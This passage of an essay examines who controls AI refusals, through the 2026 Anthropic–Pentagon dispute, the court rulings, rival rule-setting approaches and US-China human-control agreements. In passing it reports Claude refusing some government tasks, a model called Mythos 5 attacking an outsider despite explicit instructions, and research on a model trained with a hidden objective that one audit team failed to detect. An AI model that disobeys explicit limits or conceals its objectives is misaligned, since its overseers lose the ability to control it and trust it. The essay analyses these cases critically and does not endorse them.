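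AI could do for other employers what those supervisors did for Reagan. Suppose the finance minister had kept all 10,000 clerks but also had a system that could handle 70 percent of tax returns tolerably well. If the clerks refused an order, he could use the system and let the remaining returns wait. His stronger position wouldn't appear in employment figures, because he hadn't dismissed anyone. Gans makes the related point that, when wages are set, a worker at a bottleneck may become more valuable while the employer's alternative to that worker improves.

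The order in which jobs disappear also matters. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, reports research by the economist Daron Acemoglu and a colleague, who found that American firms since 1980 have often used automation to replace workers who earned a wage premium, even where other uses would have been more productive. Workers who earn such a premium often have bargaining power. If firms use AI in the same way, the people best able to refuse may be among the first replaced, as the iron moulders were at McCormick's factory.

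Bottlenecks can also give more power to the workers who remain, such as the engineers who keep a ruler's machines running. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can do so much harm.

But a small group is a less reliable check than a large one, even if each person is just as willing to refuse. When an order needed 600 of 1,000 people and each obeyed with probability 0.55, it had a 0.1 percent chance of success. Suppose instead that 20 operators each control 50 drones, and the order needs 12 of the 20. Every drone still has a human operator who could refuse to activate it. But if each operator obeys with the same probability, independently of the others, the order has a 41 percent chance of success, because the share who obey varies much more in a small group.

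## Which people decide how AI is used?

Each of the 20 drone operators in the last example could refuse an order. The company that built the drones' software might also be able to stop the attack, if it had trained the software to refuse certain targets. A court or legislature that had banned such attacks might be able to stop it too. On the tool view, "humans" decide how AI is used. That is true of all these people, but it doesn't settle who prevails when they disagree.

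In the minister's tax office, the user is the official who types a request. The operator is the ministry, which decides what the official may ask for. The maker is the company that trained the model and chose what it should refuse. The state can bind all three through its legislature and courts, and the public can vote for a different legislature. These people usually want roughly the same thing. But in 2026 the US government and one of its AI suppliers disagreed, and two courts had to consider how much say a maker may keep over how its model is used.

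### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms of this use, mostly from facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the agencies asked Claude to do.

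In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted to keep two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Dario Amodei argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could read far more of those records than any team of analysts, and in fact all of them.

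Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said his many other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

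Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that might tamper with its systems. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still discussing contract language with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

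The government's case is stronger than its social media posts suggest. An army that has built a model into its planning can't easily replace it during a war. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on. Voters also elect presidents and can remove them, but they have no such control over Amodei.

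Anthropic replied that it had never tried to run military operations. It accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it was describing what its product could safely do. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that he was holding the armed forces hostage.

### Two courts, two answers

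On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found little support for the stated security concern. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but a deployed Claude model doesn't change and Anthropic can't access it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she objected to the much wider punishment.

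By then, the government had changed its argument. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes Anthropic's complaint that Hegseth had abandoned the claim about a veto over deployed models. He now said he feared Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future version before delivering it, and that the Pentagon's tests would miss them.

This argument did better in Washington, where the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The majority had no reason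 to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic lost its case even though it has no access to deployed models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's reply that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic will train. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out.

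Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" referred to deception, because it appears in the law next to words like "sabotage", and an openly stated contract term is not deceptive. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

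In April the same court had declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Such reluctance is normal for judges, but it means courts are likely to be least willing to restrain military AI when the military is using it most.

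On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

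### What a hammer's maker can't do

The appeals court's reasoning would make no sense if Claude were a hammer. A company that sells hammers can't limit which nails buyers hit, and an army with enough good hammers doesn't need next year's model. An AI company trains its product to do some things and not others, in ways the buyer can only partly check, and the buyer will soon want the next version. The company's influence therefore continues after the sale, even if it never accesses or changes the copy it sold.

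Some of this applies to ordinary software too. National Law Review observes that, on the court's reading, a company could be a risk merely because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turns a defence against espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. But a new version of a language model may well contain a judgement about whom the army may kill or watch, which an update to accounting software rarely does.

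The public had little say under either side's proposal. Under "all lawful uses," Congress could forbid a use, but until it does, officials decide what is lawful. They often do so in secret, and the people they are watching may never learn enough to sue. The two disputed limits in Anthropic's terms would have protected those people better, but Anthropic could have dropped them, as it dropped the others, without asking anyone outside the company.

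### The dilemma of obedience

People used to stop some illegal orders by refusing to carry them out. A perfectly compliant AI system removes that check. A system that refuses illegal orders restores it, but gives power to whoever wrote the system's rules. In 1989, General Xu could refuse only for himself, whereas someone who writes a rule for a model decides what every copy will refuse, perhaps years before anyone gives the order.

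The two sides of this dilemma aren't equally bad, because the power to refuse is weaker than the power to command. A company whose model won't fire on protesters can prevent a massacre but can't order one. If the company has made its model refuse an order it should follow, the army can send soldiers instead, as long as it still has enough of them.

An AI company's power to refuse comes closer to a power to command when the army can't act without its systems, because the company can then ask for something in return for cooperating. The same is true when the company decides case by case instead of publishing a rule in advance, which would let the army plan around the rule or buy elsewhere. If the company has to approve exceptions by telephone during an operation, it is taking part in the operation, so the Pentagon had reason to worry about this.

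### Who writes the refusals

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and judgement that the company tries to give Claude. Much like Forethought, it warns that illegitimate power grabs may no longer need soldiers and officials if AI can do their work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have required, and to refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks.

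Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by asking how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and how much they are hiding. Anthropic adds that Claude can support checks and balances even where the law doesn't require them, since lawmakers may not have anticipated what AI can do.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, relies more on a ranking of instructions. The late 2025 version puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from the businesses that build on its models, then the user's. The models must not break the law themselves. OpenAI also says it won't allow anyone to use them for persecution or mass surveillance, and that humanity should control how AI is used. But "humanity", like "humans", doesn't specify which people decide.

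A third approach would have legislatures set the rules instead of companies. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, including constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. They call an agent that would obey such an order an "AI henchman". Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. They consider this especially important for agents that do government work.

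Suppose a president orders the minister's system to audit a political opponent. As long as the law forbids such requests, a system built on any of the three approaches should refuse. Now suppose the president's party repeals the law by a proper vote. A law-following system would probably carry out the audit, unless it found that a constitutional rule still prohibited it. Claude might still refuse, because the president would be using the tax office to escape accountability. An OpenAI model's response might depend on whether the audit amounted to persecution.

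People who expect a president to capture the legislature will prefer an AI system that can refuse a lawful order. But such a system puts a private company's idea of legitimacy above an elected parliament's, and it might overrule a parliament that these people voted for. Law-following AI avoids this problem, but it would obey a ruler who had gained control of the law. A constitution that is hard to amend reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

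Law-following AI also comes close to what Hegseth demanded, since a system that refuses only unlawful tasks permits all lawful uses. People would then argue about who tells the system what the law is. If it accepts whatever the government's lawyers say, it will carry out illegal orders that those lawyers have approved. If it interprets the statutes itself, its maker's training will influence how it reads them. It could wait for a judge in doubtful cases, which would work well for tax audits, where a week's delay does little harm, but badly in battle.

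All three approaches also leave out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders, which some human officials have done. Johnnie Walters refused to act on Nixon's list of enemies and later gave it to congressional investigators. Anthropic wants Claude to more or less rule out such reporting without permission, because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough. OpenAI tells its models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. This caution is sensible, because a model used by millions of people would make many false accusations. But it also means that a minister whose system refuses an order can try another system without anyone else learning that he asked.

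Written rules also have no effect unless training makes the model follow them. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked an outsider after being explicitly told not to. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. An operator who can retrain a model can remove its refusals.

US law is now an obstacle as well. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court's majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. So the refusals meant to replace the "many hands" are also grounds for excluding the AI's maker from military work.

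### If one supplier refuses, try another

Having several AI suppliers seems to stop any one company from deciding too much, and it protects the government from a company that refuses too often. Whether it also protects the public from the government depends on how the government buys AI.

Suppose the ruler who needs 600 of 1,000 agents to obey an illegal order now uses only machines, and all copies of a model make the same choice. Five suppliers each sell one model, and the models decide independently of one another. If the ruler has to use 200 machines from each supplier, he needs three of the five models to obey. If he can buy all his machines from any one supplier, he needs only one model to obey.

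| Chance that any one model obeys | One supplier | Five suppliers, 200 machines each | Five suppliers, ruler picks one that obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 98% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 41% |

Using all five suppliers is a very good safeguard if each model usually refuses, but useless if each is more likely to obey than not. In every row, letting the ruler choose is worse than having a single supplier. Real models would not be independent, since companies copy one another's methods, and a ruler can't always find out in advance which model will obey. But Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors shows how a buyer can use competition. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. That agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the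 press obtained.

A law requiring every supplier to refuse the same requests would stop a ruler from finding one that complies. This is a strong reason to put such rules into law, even for people who prefer Anthropic's rules to anything a legislature is likely to write.

Audits are meant to deal with hidden loyalties, one of the three dangers that Forethought describes. The Pentagon has a version of the same worry, since it fears that Anthropic could put secret limits in a future Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision.

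Such tests may need more access than makers like to give. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three did. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. Even a thorough audit is of limited use if the auditors work for the person they should be worried about. A general's auditors will look for loyalty to a foreign power or to the maker, but may consider loyalty to the general correct behavior. Auditors who report to a legislature would be more likely to object to it.

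Forethought also recommends sharing access, so that no small group has much better AI than the people who might need to stop it. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, announced an agreement to deliver Claude to all three branches. In principle, a congressional committee could then have examined the Pentagon's plans using AI as good as the AI that had helped write them. But the GSA is part of the executive branch, and in February it suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform as soon as the president told agencies to stop using them. Courts and legislatures that want to use AI to check the executive should probably buy it themselves. They would also need the right to see the executive's files.

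Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take the most power away from makers. Nobody can withdraw or change them remotely. In December 2026 the best of them were only a few months behind the best commercial models, though presumably further behind the models that companies keep for their own use.

This protects a small company or an opposition party from being cut off. But a ruler can download the same model, and anyone with modest skills can train it to stop refusing requests. If every AI company refused to help him, he could still use this somewhat weaker model. He would also get more out of it than his opponents would, like the minister with his 20 million tax files.

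### "Human control" in Shenzhen

Governments also make a version of the claim that humans decide. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They discussed military AI more generally when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19.

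Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI differ. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, because it would let machines make thousands of decisions in an operation that one person had started. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes China's news agency as saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

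TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a human has to do, or how anyone would check. The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons may eventually settle some of these questions for wars between states.

All of these versions leave open which humans are in control. If a president alone commands an army of obedient machines, that army is under human control. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Trump tells Xi that there will never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". He was talking about relations between the two countries, not about AI. But an agreement on human control would be compatible with the two of them being in charge of everything.

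The nuclear agreement has the same gap. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, but other people have to carry out the order, and some of them might refuse if it were plainly mad. If machines replaced all of those people, no person could refuse the order, but a human would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi agreed.

It would be unfair to expect two rival governments to write each other's constitutions. China's leaders would never accept an agreement that let Americans decide how many Chinese officers must consent to an order, and American leaders would never accept the reverse. But both governments fear a war that starts because a machine misreads radar data, and requiring a human decision could help prevent one, even if it does nothing else for either country's citizens.

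A treaty could still keep some people able to refuse orders without mentioning constitutions, for instance by requiring a separate human crew for every ten armed machines. Two governments that feared each other's automated armies might both gain from such a rule. But compliance would be hard to verify, because the same machine can usually run with or without its crew. A leader who wanted fewer people able to refuse would also have no reason to propose the rule.
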